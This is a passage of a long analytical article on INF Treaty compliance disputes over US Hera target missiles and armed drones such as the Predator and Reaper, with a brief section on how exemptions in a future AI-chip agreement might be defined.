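# Disputes over target missiles, armed drones and Aegis Ashore launchers under the INF Treaty, and what they suggest for exempt AI hardware

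## What the INF Treaty banned and how it defined a missile

Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in Washington on 8 December 1987, and it entered into force on 1 June 1988. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all their ground-launched ballistic and cruise missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km, and never to build or flight-test such missiles again. Russia and other successor states inherited the Soviet obligations. The Treaty lasted until the United States withdrew on 2 August 2019. Russia then announced a moratorium on deploying such missiles, which it dropped in 2025, as Xiaodon Liang reported in *Russia Cancels Intermediate-Range Missile Moratorium* (2025).

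The Treaty still allowed much similar hardware, including ship-launched cruise missiles of the same range, research rockets that flew the same distances and missile-defence interceptors. In 2014 Russia publicly accused the United States of violating the Treaty with three programmes, in reply to a US charge that Russia had tested a banned cruise missile. Much of the dispute depended on a few definitions in Articles II, VI and VII.

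### Origins and basic ban

The Treaty grew out of alarm over the SS-20, a missile the Soviet Union began to deploy in 1977. It travelled on a mobile launcher, carried three warheads and could reach most of NATO's European members from Soviet territory, but almost none of the United States. NATO had nothing comparable in Western Europe. If a war began there, the United States might have to answer an SS-20 attack with long-range missiles from its own soil, and so invite an attack on its own cities. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*, people at the time questioned whether the United States would "trade New York for Bonn".

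In December 1979 NATO adopted a "dual-track" policy. It would deploy 108 Pershing II ballistic missiles and 464 ground-launched cruise missiles in five European countries from 1983, while the United States tried to negotiate limits with Moscow. Reagan proposed in November 1981 that both sides give up such missiles altogether. Soviet negotiators walked out two years later, when the first American missiles arrived, and came back in 1985. They had wanted to count British and French weapons on the American side and to keep some missiles in Asia. By July 1987 Gorbachev had dropped both conditions and accepted a worldwide ban.

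The Soviet Union eliminated 1,846 missiles and the United States 846, which gives the total of 2,692 in the Arms Control Association's *The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty at a Glance*. Inspectors from each country watched the other destroy its missiles and could keep visiting listed sites for ten years afterwards. Those inspection rights expired on 31 May 2001, so when the accusations came in 2014, neither side could use the Treaty to inspect the hardware in question.

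The Treaty divided the banned missiles into two bands by range. The parties had to eliminate "shorter-range" missiles (500 to 1,000 km) within 18 months and "intermediate-range" missiles (above 1,000 and up to 5,500 km) within three years. They also had to eliminate the missiles' launchers. The ban covered missiles with nuclear or conventional warheads. The parties could keep the warheads and guidance systems and reuse them in other weapons.

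Under Article VI, neither party could produce or flight-test missiles in either band, or produce any stages or launchers for them. The Reagan administration explained these bans in an article-by-article analysis it sent to the Senate with the Treaty, which appears in the White House's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty Message from the President of the United States* (1988). It took "produce" to cover any industrial activity involving the construction of even one missile, including one for a third country. It saw the flight-test ban as a support for the production ban, because a government might build a missile in secret but could hardly test it properly without the United States noticing, and its generals would have little confidence in an untested missile. Laboratory research and design work stayed legal.

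Article VI also contains an early attempt to deal with lookalikes. The Soviet Union was building a long-range missile, the SS-25, which the Treaty did not limit but whose first stage looked like that of the banned SS-20. If the Treaty had simply banned the production of SS-20 stages, every new SS-25 could have caused a dispute. The negotiators therefore allowed each side to build a longer-range missile with one stage "outwardly similar to, but not interchangeable with" a stage of a banned one. Each country could produce only one kind of lookalike stage.

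The two sides backed up the wording with inspections. The United States gained the right to keep inspectors at the gates of the plant at Votkinsk where Soviet workers assembled both missiles. In May 1988 the Soviet side also promised that no shipment leaving a monitored plant would be at least as big as a bare SS-20 without its front section but smaller than the canister in which an SS-20 travelled. American inspectors could then ignore anything smaller than the canister. Few of the Treaty's other exemptions came with such a concrete check.

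### The test for a banned missile

Article II defines a ballistic missile as one that follows a ballistic trajectory over most of its flight, which means its engines burn at the start and it then coasts. It defines a cruise missile as an "unmanned, self-propelled vehicle" that stays up by aerodynamic lift over most of its flight, as an aeroplane does. Under the Treaty, a missile launched from the ground counts as a ground-launched ballistic missile (GLBM) or ground-launched cruise missile (GLCM) only if it is also a "weapon-delivery vehicle".

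According to the White House's analysis, the ban covers only missiles that are ground-launched, are weapon-delivery vehicles, and have a range between 500 and 5,500 km.

Whether a missile met the first condition, being ground-launched, was usually a plain matter of fact. The US Navy's Tomahawk, a cruise missile with a range inside the forbidden band, was legal because it was launched from ships and submarines. Navies and air forces often test their missiles on land, however, where it is cheaper and easier to collect data. Under Article VII(11), a missile tested this way did not count as "ground-launched", even if it flew 2,000 km, provided that it was not meant for use from the ground and was launched from a fixed launcher at a test site. The launcher had to be used only for tests and be distinguishable from the launchers of ground-based missiles.

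The second condition caused more trouble. Article II defines fifteen terms, but "weapon-delivery vehicle" is not among them. Article VII(1) partly fills this gap with a type rule. If a party has flight-tested or deployed a ballistic or cruise missile for weapon delivery, then "all missiles of that type" count as weapon-delivery vehicles, including those never tested or deployed for that purpose.

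Suppose a country flies twenty rockets of the same type, nineteen carrying scientific instruments and one carrying a dummy warhead. Under the treaty, all twenty count as weapon-delivery vehicles, and so does every rocket of that type still in storage. The dummy is enough because the White House's analysis counts a test with any type of warhead device "or simulation thereof". The rule was meant to make accusations provable. A government that suspected a violation needed evidence about only one missile, rather than proof that each missile had a history as a weapon.

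Applying the rule requires knowing which missiles are of the same type, and Article II does not define "type" either. In 1988, senators asked whether the Soviet Union could develop a missile much like the SS-20, test it first beyond 5,500 km and then test it at the banned ranges. Reagan's officials conceded that the Treaty did not forbid this. The State Department later qualified that answer in a letter. It wrote that if the long-range test used a different configuration from the other tests, with different booster stages or a different set of warheads, the missile flown at the banned ranges could count as a new type that the Treaty covered. The Congressional Research Service notes that the letter did not indicate whether the Soviet Union agreed.

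The United States and the Soviet Union supplied the missing definition of a weapon-delivery vehicle in an exchange of diplomatic notes at Geneva on 12 May 1988, shortly before the Treaty took effect. The notes also settled a question their ministers had been discussing, which was whether the Treaty covered missiles carrying weapons based on technologies that nobody had yet built. Under the notes, published in the U.S. State Department's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (INF Treaty)*, a weapon-delivery vehicle is any ground-launched ballistic or cruise missile in the 500 to 5,500 km range that a party has flight-tested or deployed "to carry or be used as a weapon". A weapon is "any warhead, mechanism or device" designed to damage or destroy any target it is directed against. The words "or be used as" cover a missile that has no separate warhead and does its damage by crashing into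 the target. The governments excepted interceptors and recorded a common understanding that the Treaty did not cover vehicles that were not for delivering weapons.

The Senate had made its consent conditional on Soviet agreement that these notes had the same force as the Treaty. The US embassy in Moscow proposed this in a note of 28 May, the Soviet government accepted in a reply dated 29 May, and the two sides exchanged ratification documents on 1 June. Anyone arguing about the Treaty afterwards had to treat the definition as part of it.

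Under the definition, a missile's status depends on what its owner has done with missiles of that type, not on what an engineer could turn them into. A rocket with the motors and range of a banned missile is not a weapon-delivery vehicle so long as nobody has tested or deployed one of its type as a weapon. That suited both countries in 1988, because each wanted to keep flying rockets for research. But it also meant that a foreign government watching such a rocket through satellites and radar had to judge its legal status partly from things it could not easily see, such as what the nose cone contained. No court could settle disagreements over the definition, so the parties could only discuss them in a body called the Special Verification Commission.

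### Measuring range

The third condition needs a way of deciding how far a missile can fly, and Article VII(4) has two. (Anyone who looks the paragraph up in the copy at the Reagan Library (1987) should know that it misprints the upper limit as 500 km. The State Department's copy has the correct figure, 5,500.)

The treaty defined the range of a new GLBM as the greatest distance to which it had been tested. For a new GLCM, the range was the greatest distance the missile could cover "in its standard design mode flying until fuel exhaustion", measured by projecting its flight path onto the Earth's surface. Neither rule applied to the older missiles that Article III listed by name, such as the SS-20 and the Pershing II, which the treaty banned regardless of range.

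Under these two rules, a ballistic missile can be legal when a cruise missile of equal reach is banned. If each could fly 900 km but their owner never tested either beyond 450 km, the ballistic missile would be legal because its range under the Treaty would be 450 km, while the cruise missile would be banned because it has enough fuel to fly 900 km.

The difference has a technical reason. A ballistic missile follows a predictable path, so a foreign government can watch a test and measure the distance. A cruise missile can turn, circle and change height, and it can land with fuel to spare, so observers learn little from one flight about how far it could have gone. The Congressional Research Service notes that an analyst would also need estimates of the missile's weight and how much fuel it holds. An accusation about a cruise missile's range is therefore likely to rest on a calculation, which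 the accused government can dispute without disputing anything the other side saw.

The ballistic rule is easier to check but leaves a gap at the top of the range. Maynard Glitman, the chief American negotiator, told senators in 1988 that a single test beyond 5,500 km would make a missile "strategic" and put it outside the INF Treaty, even if it flew shorter distances in numerous later tests. The State Department tried to narrow this gap with its letter about different configurations. Russia's later tests of the RS-26 missile raised the question again. Four flights are on public record. The first two followed a route of about 5,800 km, though the first failed, and the next two covered only about 2,050 km. Some analysts outside government called this a violation. Others answered that the one successful long flight made the missile strategic, and on Glitman's reading they were right, at least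 if the payload stayed the same. Some analysts suspected that it had changed. Washington never charged Russia with a violation over the RS-26.

### The accusations of summer 2014

The charge Washington did make, about a cruise missile, first appeared publicly in July 2014 in the U.S. State Department's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2014). The Department had concluded that Russia was violating the ban on owning, building or flight-testing GLCMs in the forbidden range, and on owning or building their launchers. It set out the relevant articles, including the type rule, the fuel-exhaustion rule and the exception for testing naval missiles on land, but did not name the missile or describe the evidence. It also stated briefly that all US activities in 2013 had been consistent with the Treaty.

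American officials had been raising the matter with Moscow in private since May 2013, according to Shannon Kile, in *Russian–US nuclear arms control*, a chapter of the SIPRI Yearbook. Russia's Foreign Ministry answered in public on Wednesday, 30 July 2014. It called the charge baseless and said that it had complaints of its own, a reply that The Moscow Times' *Russia Shrugs Off U.S. Accusations of Nuclear Treaty Violation* (2014) covered the next day. TASS's *US statements that Russia breaks INF Treaty unfounded* has all three:

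- The United States was using target missiles in missile-defence tests whose characteristics were similar to those of shorter- and intermediate-range missiles.
- It was producing armed drones that "clearly fall under" the Treaty's definition of land-based cruise missiles.
- It planned to deploy in Poland and Romania the Mk-41, a naval launcher able to fire intermediate-range cruise missiles, and the Ministry said that the land-based version could "be regarded as a direct violation" of the Treaty.

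Two days later the Ministry issued a second statement with the same list and firmer language about the launchers. In Kile's English version, putting the launchers on land "will be a flagrant violation". The United States had not yet installed any in either country.

None of these complaints was new. Thomas Moore, who had worked on arms control for the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, argued in Arms Control Wonk's *Russia Claims U.S. INF Violations* (2014) that Moscow had raised similar points before without result and was repeating them in public only because Washington had gone public first. He may well have been right about the timing, though a complaint made for tactical reasons can still be sound. His objection to the wording is stronger, because the Ministry did not say which characteristics the target missiles shared with banned ones, or which drones it meant. The Treaty's test for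 a complete missile was also based on ground launch, weapon delivery and range, not "similar characteristics." The drone complaint is closer to the text, since it relies directly on the definition of a cruise missile in Article II. The Mk-41 complaint concerns a launcher, and the Treaty had separate type rules for launchers.

Washington rejected all three complaints. Analysts outside government were less categorical, Kile found, above all about the Mk-41.

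### AI chips

An agreement to limit AI hardware would need definitions of the same kind. An AI accelerator is a chip built to do the arithmetic of AI models quickly, chiefly by multiplying large grids of numbers. Developers use accelerators for both training and inference. Training sets a model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds, and for the largest models it occupies many thousands of chips for weeks or months. Inference runs the finished model to produce outputs, and for a small model one chip can be enough. People who propose limits on chips reason that the most capable models, which may also be the most dangerous, need very large numbers of them. Chips are also physical objects made by a handful of companies, so inspectors could count them more easily than they could track software or ideas. But hardly anyone wants to ban every chip that can do this arithmetic. Closely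 related chips draw the graphics in home gaming computers and run simulations in university laboratories, and many kinds of businesses depend on inference every day. A workable limit would therefore probably exempt some consumer, research or inference hardware, and its drafters would have to define where each exemption stops. As of December 2026, no binding international agreement limits AI chips, and the rules in force are national ones, such as US export controls.

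## Target missiles: the Hera dispute

The oldest of the three Russian complaints concerned Hera, a rocket that the US Army launched as a target for missile-defence tests. Hera took off from the ground and flew about 1,000 km, so it met two of the three conditions for a banned missile. The two governments disagreed about the third condition (weapon delivery) and about Article VII(12), which let each side keep launching research rockets at the banned ranges.

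### The rocket and why the Army wanted it

In 1991 Congress called for better defences against theatre missiles, meaning missiles fired within a region rather than between continents. The Army was developing new interceptors and needed targets to test them. In 1992 it hired Coleman Aerospace, which took the second and third stages of the Minuteman II, an intercontinental missile that the Air Force was retiring, and joined them into a smaller two-stage rocket called Hera. Coleman guided it with a section of the Pershing II, one of the missiles the United States had given up under the INF Treaty. Hera was about 12 metres long, weighed about 11 tonnes and first flew on 24 April 1995, at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico.

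The Army planned flights of up to about 1,200 km because relying on shorter ones inside White Sands "would place artificial limits on system test capabilities", according to the U.S. Army Space and Strategic Defense Command's *Theater Missile Defense (TMD) Extended Test Range Final Environmental Impact Statement* (1994). Physics supports this, because a ballistic missile must fly faster to go farther. Ignoring air resistance and the curve of the Earth, it needs a launch speed of at least √(gR) to cover a distance R, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. That is about 2.2 km per second for 500 km and 3.1 km per second for 1,000 km. The missile comes down as fast as it went up, so an interceptor that can hit the 500 km missile may well miss the 1,000 km one.

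The Army also wanted its targets to be "threat-representative", meaning they should behave like missiles an enemy might fire. The better Hera did this, the more it resembled the missiles the United States had promised not to build.

The U.S. Army Space and Strategic Defense Command expected about 100 flight tests between 1995 and 2000, counting target flights, interceptor flights and interceptions. Some targets would launch from well outside White Sands, at Fort Wingate in New Mexico or Green River in Utah, and fly towards the range. Testing over land let crews collect and study the debris.

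### How Russia raised the complaint

Both governments date Russia's complaint about Hera to about 1999, long before the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile. *The Enduring Complexity of Compliance Disputes* (Stefanovich, 2020) quotes a Russian Foreign Ministry statement that gives that year. The US State Department dated the complaint to "approximately 18 years ago" in a December 2017 fact sheet, which appears in Defense Mirror's *US Refutes Russian Allegations of US Noncompliance with INF Treaty* (2017).

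The two sides first discussed the matter privately in the Special Verification Commission. By the Commission's 26th session in December 2000, Russian officials had been raising Hera for a year, according to the Arms Control Association's *Agreement to End INF Inspections Signed*. US officials said the complaint had initially "puzzled" Washington. Steven Steiner, the US representative to the Commission, replied that the use of Hera fully complied with the Treaty.

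The argument had reached the press a month earlier, on 15 November, when unnamed Russian sources told a news agency that Moscow wanted the United States to stop the tests and destroy its stock of Heras (Interfax, *Russia Wants U.S. To End Hera Ballistic Missile Production*, 2000). They called Hera a medium-range missile, which Article VI forbade the United States to build or test, and warned that the Americans could soon deploy hundreds. They also said that the Treaty required the elimination of the Minuteman II. That was wrong, because the Minuteman II flew about twice as far as the Treaty's upper limit and Article III did not name it.

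Five days later Gennady Khromov, who had taken part in the INF negotiations, published the fullest statement of the Russian case, *The Use of "Hera" Missile Violates the INF Treaty* (2000), on armscontrol.ru. In February 2001 Lieutenant General Vyacheslav Romanov of the Russian general staff repeated the charge in Moscow. RFE/RL's *Moscow Says U.S. Rocket Test Violates 1987 Accord* (2001) reports that he compared Hera with the Oka, or SS-23, a missile of similar range that Moscow had scrapped because Washington insisted. The comparison adds little to the legal case, since the negotiators had put the SS-23 on the Treaty's list by name, but it helps explain Moscow's resentment.

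Accounts differ on how much Russia demanded. Stefanovich writes that Russia had been looking for a technical solution and apparently did not insist on eliminating the American systems until 2019. But Interfax, citing anonymous sources, reported in 2000 that Russia had demanded that the United States destroy its stock of Heras. The Commission did not meet between 2003 and 2016, by Stefanovich's count, and the complaint stayed unresolved.

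### The conditions in Article VII(12)

The Treaty had an exception for interceptors but none that named their targets. The United States relied instead on Article VII(12), the paragraph on "booster systems". A country could launch a booster system at the forbidden ranges if it met these conditions:

- The stages were of types that already existed when the Treaty took effect on 1 June 1988.
- They were different from the stages of the missiles named in Article III.
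- The country used the booster only for research and development, "to test objects other than the booster systems themselves".
- It had no more than 35 launchers for such boosters at any one time.
- The launchers were fixed, stood above ground and were at research launch sites that the country had declared.

The launching country also had to announce the date and place of each launch at least ten days ahead, under Article IX(6). Reagan administration officials told the Senate that these notices would help stop anyone from testing banned missiles "under the guise of research and development boosters". But the same paragraph that created the exemption barred inspections of the research launch sites. Russian analysts would know when and where to point their satellites but had no right to examine the rocket or its payload.

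**Stages.** Hera plainly met the condition about Article III. The American missiles on that list were the Pershing IA, the Pershing II and a ground-launched cruise missile, and Hera used none of their stages. It also looked different from them. Hera's first stage was 1.32 metres in diameter, while both stages of the Pershing II were 1.02 metres, according to the measurements the two governments exchanged in an annex to the Treaty, the *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Establishment of the Data Base* (1987).

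The Pershing guidance section needs separate treatment because guidance equipment is not a stage. The Congressional Research Service points out that each side could remove guidance sets before destroying its missiles and reuse them in systems that the Treaty did not limit. Reusing the guidance section was therefore a violation only if Hera was itself a banned missile, and in that case Russia did not need the guidance to prove its claim.

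There is slightly more doubt about whether the stages were of an existing type. The Minuteman II had been in service since the 1960s, but engineers changed how its second stage steered for use in Hera. The original motor turned the missile by injecting liquid into the exhaust, while the modified one used a nozzle on a flexible seal. Since the Treaty did not define "type", a strict reader could say that this made it a new type of stage. Khromov mentioned "certain modifications" but did not base an argument on them. The change seems too small to matter, though the Treaty has no rule for how large a change would make a new type.

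In the Memorandum of Understanding, the United States declared 30 launchers for research boosters at eleven sites, five fewer than the limit of 35. The Soviet Union declared five launchers at two sites. None of the Russian complaints of 2000 and 2001 alleged that the United States had exceeded the limit.

The 1987 list of sites includes White Sands, with four launchers, and Green River, with two. It does not include Fort Wingate, where the Army launched Hera twelve times between 1997 and 2004 and once more in 2009. The U.S. Army White Sands Missile Range's *Ballistic Missile Defense Organization (BMDO) Fort Wingate Launch Complex Environmental Assessment* (1999) dealt with new construction at Fort Wingate, which was already an established launch complex.

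That does not prove a violation, because the two sides updated their data every six months under Article IX and the United States could have added Fort Wingate after 1987. The State Department's 2017 fact sheet lists declared sites among the exemption's conditions and asserts that the United States met them all. It adds that Russia received "notification and documentation", according to Defense Mirror. There appears to be no public record that Fort Wingate itself was declared. If it was not, every Hera launch from there fell outside the exemption, whatever its purpose.

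Neither Khromov nor the sources who spoke to Interfax mentioned Fort Wingate, which is some evidence that the declaration existed. If the United States sent the required notices, Russian officials knew each Hera's launch site and could have checked it against the list. A launch from an undeclared site would have given them a much simpler case than the one they made.

The Treaty measured a ballistic missile's range by its longest test, and the Congressional Research Service reports that Hera flew around 1,000 km. Once it had flown that far, Hera counted as a missile of that range even on shorter flights. The United States therefore could not have resolved the problem by pointing out that Fort Wingate is roughly 400 km from White Sands, which is below the Treaty's lower limit.

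A smaller uncertainty is whether the declared White Sands site included an extension area north of the range. In 1994 the Army was also studying Hera launches from that area, but the Memorandum gives only a single point for White Sands, to the nearest minute of latitude and longitude.

### What the booster was testing

Most of the argument was about the words "to test objects other than the booster systems themselves". Khromov read "objects" as payloads that a rocket carries into the upper atmosphere or beyond. Khromov wrote that an interception test is different because the Army tests its interceptor against the missile rather than against a payload. The most convenient target is a regular intermediate-range missile, and Khromov thought the Pentagon had simply built one.

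Khromov's reading fits the ordinary idea of a booster as a rocket that lifts something. But Khromov quoted the clause only as far as the word "objects". The words that follow, "other than the booster systems themselves", exclude only the booster and do not require the object to travel on it. An interceptor on the ground therefore qualifies, as does a radar, and the Army launched Hera to test both.

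The American explanation of 1988 gives this some support. The White House told the Senate that Article VII(12) was essential for continuing research on "advanced concepts for strategic reentry vehicles and defensive systems". A re-entry vehicle is the heat-resistant shell that protects a warhead as it falls back through the atmosphere. Reagan's officials wrote this explanation seven years before Hera flew, so they were not trying to justify Hera. They clearly thought the exemption covered missile-defence research.

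However, they did not say that it covered targets. The Reagan administration was also working on sensors and experimental weapons for shooting down missiles, and "defensive systems" could have meant such devices carried on a booster. The document was also one side's account of a shared text. Khromov had been involved in the talks, but he was writing almost thirteen years after the signing and cited no record of what the negotiators had said. On the wording alone, the American reading is better.

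Flights on which Hera was alone are harder to defend. The Russian sources quoted by Interfax said it was widely known that at the start Hera "was tested as a separate unit". This is quite plausible, because engineers normally want to fly a new rocket before relying on it in an expensive interception test. If a flight's only purpose was to find out whether the Hera booster worked, it did not meet the clause's condition that boosters fly "only" to test something else.

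The State Department accepted this rule in its fact sheet, explaining that a missile "must not be used to test its own booster system". It said the purpose of the launches was the development of missile defences, "not the development of the target missiles themselves". That is a fair description of the programme as a whole, but it does not establish what happened on the early flights. In its 1994 paperwork, however, the U.S. Army Space and Strategic Defense Command listed the development of target missiles among the activities that supported the programme, and counted the flight of a target by itself as a "flight test".

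A target flying alone can still have a legitimate object, for example if a radar crew uses it to practise tracking. The United States could have made almost any first flight lawful by also using it to test radars or train their crews. The test plans that would show whether it did so in 1995 do not appear to be public. The strict Russian view also has a practical problem, because the Treaty gave each country the right to build booster systems from old stages, and nobody can safely use a new combination of stages without trying it first. The negotiators may have expected some trial flights, but they did not write that down.

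White Sands is only about 160 km long, so a flight that stayed inside it could not have reached the distances the Treaty banned. If all the early solo flights stayed inside White Sands, Hera did not yet have a range that the Treaty covered. That defence would have weakened once Hera made a longer flight, because the type rule on weapon delivery also covered earlier tests.

### Whether a mock warhead made Hera a weapon

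The United States' second defence was that Hera was not a weapon-delivery vehicle. According to the Congressional Research Service, the target missiles never carried warheads, so nobody ever tested them for weapon delivery.

The second half of that sentence does not follow from the first, because the White House's 1988 analysis also counted flights with a "simulation" of a warhead. Governments very rarely put a live nuclear warhead on a test missile, so a rule that ignored dummy warheads would have exempted almost every test.

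Hera probably carried something that resembled a warhead. An interceptor has to find and hit the front end of an incoming missile, so a target without a realistic front end would be a poor test. The Ballistic Missile Defense Organization's *Short Range Air Drop Target System* describes a re-entry vehicle on a related target, which used the same rocket motor as Hera's first stage. American officials also reportedly told the Russians that Hera simulated an incoming land-based missile, though this account comes from the Russian side, through Interfax.

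Whether a mock re-entry vehicle is a "simulation" of a warhead depends on how much weight the test's purpose should have. It arguably is one, because the shell is shaped like the real thing and comes down the same way. The argument against this relies on the diplomatic notes of May 1988, under which a weapon had to be designed to damage or destroy its target, but the shell on Hera was there for an interceptor to destroy. The notes were also binding, unlike the White House's analysis.

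Taken literally, though, the notes would also excuse the dummy on an ordinary weapon test, since a dummy damages nothing there either. It makes more sense to distinguish flights meant to show that a missile can deliver a warhead from flights meant to show that an interceptor can stop one. Hera's interception tests were of the second kind. But one flight can provide both kinds of information, and a foreign government cannot see which kind the engineers wanted. Stefanovich reports that Russia complained that the Americans often flew their targets through the "full flight cycle from launch to impact". When an interceptor missed, or the Army did not fire one, Hera fell to earth as a weapon would have.

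The claim that Hera never carried a warhead is therefore weaker than it sounds, and Article VII(12) was the better defence. The White House described that paragraph as covering boosters that might otherwise count as banned missiles because of their range and "the payload that is tested". Its first example of permitted research was on re-entry vehicles. The paragraph would have had little use if it applied only to payloads that looked nothing like a weapon, so a launch that met all five conditions could carry a mock re-entry vehicle.

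If the Army had flown a Hera with a mock re-entry vehicle in 1995 purely to see whether the rocket worked, that launch would have been outside the exemption, and Russia could have called it a test for weapon delivery. Under the type rule, every other Hera would then have counted as a weapon-delivery vehicle too, including those the Army later used in ordinary interception tests. No public evidence shows that such a flight took place. Still, the Interfax report's one-sentence remark about early solo tests was potentially more damaging to the American position than Khromov's argument about payloads.

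### Other kinds of target, and the years up to 2019

Khromov pointed out that the United States could instead have used ballistic missiles with ranges under 500 km, rockets launched from aircraft, or computer modelling. He supposed that the Pentagon had found these too complicated and expensive.

In fact it used the first two as well as Hera. The U.S. Army Space and Strategic Defense Command's *USAKA Temporary Extended Test Range EA* describes a plan to fire up to eight targets towards Kwajalein Atoll, in the Pacific, over distances of 350 to 500 km. A ballistic missile that had never flown 500 km was outside the ban, so these launches did not need Article VII(12). The longest flights left little margin, since the ban included 500 km itself. As the Army had already said, short flights could not show whether a defence would work against faster missiles.

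Launching a target from the air solved the legal problem without shortening the flight. The target that shared Hera's motor, which was about 8.5 metres long and weighed about 9 tonnes, was dropped from an aircraft and descended on parachutes before its engine lit. The Treaty limited only ground-launched missiles, so its conditions about declared sites, launchers and research purposes did not apply. In the Missile Defense Agency's *Development and Demonstration of the Long Range Air Launch Target System*, the stated purpose is "to develop and demonstrate (through a flight test)" the target system itself. A ground-launched booster of Treaty range could not have claimed the exemption for a flight with that purpose.

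Even then, the type rule on weapon delivery still applied, because it covered ballistic missiles however a country launched them. If an air-dropped target had counted as a test for weapon delivery, any ground-launched target of the same type would have become a weapon-delivery vehicle too. The United States could reasonably answer that the air-dropped target was a different type because it used one motor and Hera used two. At least one air launch also failed. In December 2009, an air-dropped target from Hera's manufacturer did not ignite and fell into the ocean, which spoiled a test of the Army's THAAD interceptor.

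The Pentagon went on buying ground-launched targets. In 2007 it was planning a new family of them for launch from land, sea and air, and its land sites included Kodiak in Alaska and Fort Wingate, neither of which was on the 1987 list. In 2013 it gave Coleman, by then part of L-3, a $74 million contract for more medium-range targets. The legal arguments hardly changed. When Russia revived its complaint in 2014, the Pentagon official Brian McKeon told Congress that the Treaty "explicitly permits the use of older booster stages" for research, including as targets, according to the Congressional Research Service. The Treaty's explicit permission covers boosters, and extending it to targets is an interpretation, although a good one.

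By this time it was open to question whether target launches were still "only for research and development purposes", though the Russian side does not seem to have pressed the point. THAAD was still in development when Hera first flew. By 2014 the Army had THAAD in service, and launching a target to check how well soldiers can operate a finished system is not obviously research. The U.S. Army Space and Strategic Defense Command had written in 1994 that its tests would serve both "developmental and operational requirements". The Treaty did not define research and development, so its text does not separate it from operational testing.

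In February 2019, after Washington had demanded that Russia destroy its 9M729 cruise missile, Russia's Defence Ministry called on the United States to eliminate all the systems Russia had complained about, including target missiles. The Treaty ended that August. Late in the year the United States tested a prototype of a new intermediate-range ballistic missile. Stefanovich notes that it may have used motors and front sections similar to those of the targets, though nobody has reliably confirmed this. If it did, Russia had been right to think that the target programme would make it easier to build a weapon, but the later use of Hera's parts would not change whether Hera had been legal under the Treaty.

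## Armed drones: whether a reusable aircraft was a cruise missile

Russia's second complaint was about armed drones, uncrewed aircraft that fire missiles or drop bombs and then usually fly home. The United States had flown them in combat since 2001, when it sent armed Predators to Afghanistan. Nobody disputed that Hera was a ballistic missile, but the two governments disagreed about whether a Predator was a missile. Russia based its case on the definition of a cruise missile in Article II(2), and that case was stronger than American officials admitted.

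### The Pentagon's own doubts

The Predator was originally an unarmed reconnaissance aircraft, about 8 metres long, which US forces flew over Bosnia in the 1990s. On 1 May 2000 General John Jumper, chief of the Air Force's Air Combat Command, announced that he intended to arm it. The Air Force chose the Hellfire, a 44 kg laser-guided missile that Army helicopters fired at tanks. According to Air & Space Magazine's *Hellfire Meets Predator*, a committee of government lawyers then had to decide whether a Predator carrying Hellfires was a ground-launched cruise missile.

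Long before Russia complained, American officials had worried that armed drones might count as cruise missiles under the INF Treaty. Air & Space Magazine reports that the treaty prompted Congress to give the Pentagon's joint drone office authority over "nonlethal" drones only. The restriction was a precaution rather than a legal finding that the treaty covered armed drones.

The Air Force planned to begin the trials on 17 November 2000, but Ramon Lopez reported in *Flight International* that month that it had suspended them while lawyers studied the Treaty. He noted that the Predator's range fell within the band the Treaty prohibited. According to Scott's *Intermediate-range Nuclear Forces Treaty* (2001), an answer to a reader's question on an aviation website, the State Department raised the objection.

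The Pentagon cleared the trials in December. Its memorandum, *Compliance Certification of Predator Tests and the DARPA/USAF X-45A* (U.S. Department of Defense, 2000), also covers an experimental combat drone. Officials blacked out the legal reasoning before releasing the memorandum, but left in a warning that some changes, "such as plans to locate UCAVs [unmanned combat aircraft] in Europe", would need another review. The warning probably had more to do with the treaty limiting conventional forces in Europe, which the Pentagon's reviewers considered at the same time, because the INF ban applied wherever the drones were based.

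Two brief accounts from the period give different reasons for the decision. Cole (2000) wrote in *Warplanes* in August, before the formal certification, that officials now considered an armed Predator legal because it was meant to return to base. Scott wrote that the reviewers relied on the Treaty's phrase "weapon-delivery vehicle", which they thought was specific enough to exclude armed drones, but warned that such aircraft might count as cruise missiles in future. The reviewers' reasoning would be strange, since an aircraft carrying missiles fits the phrase rather well. Cole's explanation is closer to what the United States later told Russia.

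Some people in the Pentagon still saw a problem with operational combat drones. Aviation Week's *Treaty Friendly* suggested that a naval version could solve it, presumably because the Treaty did not limit weapons launched from ships.

### The complaint and the American replies

Russia first objected to armed drones in the Special Verification Commission "over 15 years ago", according to a State Department fact sheet of December 2017 reproduced by Defense Mirror, which means 2002 at the latest. But Scott wrote in December 2001 that Russia had raised no serious objection because it wanted armed drones of its own. Both accounts could be right if Russia first objected in 2002, or if it objected earlier and the Commission kept the matter private.

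The Russian Foreign Ministry made the complaint public in 2014 without naming any drone. It repeated the complaint after the State Department published its 2017 compliance report, and said it had received "no constructive feedback so far", TASS reported. Russia had a military reason to press the complaint. Breaking Defense (2018) noted that Russia's broad reading of the treaty would ban the Predator and its larger successor, the Reaper, and that the United States had a major advantage in this field.

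The American position was that the Treaty did not restrict "two-way, reusable" armed drones, because the word "missile" referred to one-way systems. The fact sheet listed five such drones in American service: the Hunter, Shadow, Predator, Gray Eagle and Reaper. The Congressional Research Service sets out three further arguments:

- Pilots on the ground fly the drones by remote control, so the drones are not necessarily "unmanned".
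- Drones take off and land like aircraft and leave no launcher behind.
- They are platforms that carry weapons and are not weapons themselves.

The Pentagon's Brian McKeon called the Russian claim "clearly and demonstrably false" in June 2015, according to the Atlantic Council's *Top Pentagon Official Disputes Russian Claims that Aegis Ashore Violates INF Treaty*. The Treaty's wording does not justify that much confidence.

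### The definition, word by word

The Reaper is a good test case because its size and weapons make it look like an ordinary combat aircraft. It has a wingspan of about 20 metres and can carry Hellfire missiles and 230 kg guided bombs. The US Air Force gives its range as about 1,850 km.

The weakest of the American arguments is that a Reaper is not "unmanned" because an operator controls it remotely. "Unmanned" ordinarily means that nobody is aboard, and nobody is aboard a Reaper. The State Department's own fact sheet calls these aircraft "unmanned aerial vehicles". If remote control made a vehicle manned, a government could exempt a cruise missile from the Treaty by letting an operator steer it over a video link.

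The Reaper is self-propelled and held up by lift, since it relies on its turboprop engine and long wings for the whole flight. The Congressional Research Service writes that drones do not necessarily meet the definition of "unmanned and self-propelled", but the only reason it gives is that they have a remote pilot, who has nothing to do with propulsion.

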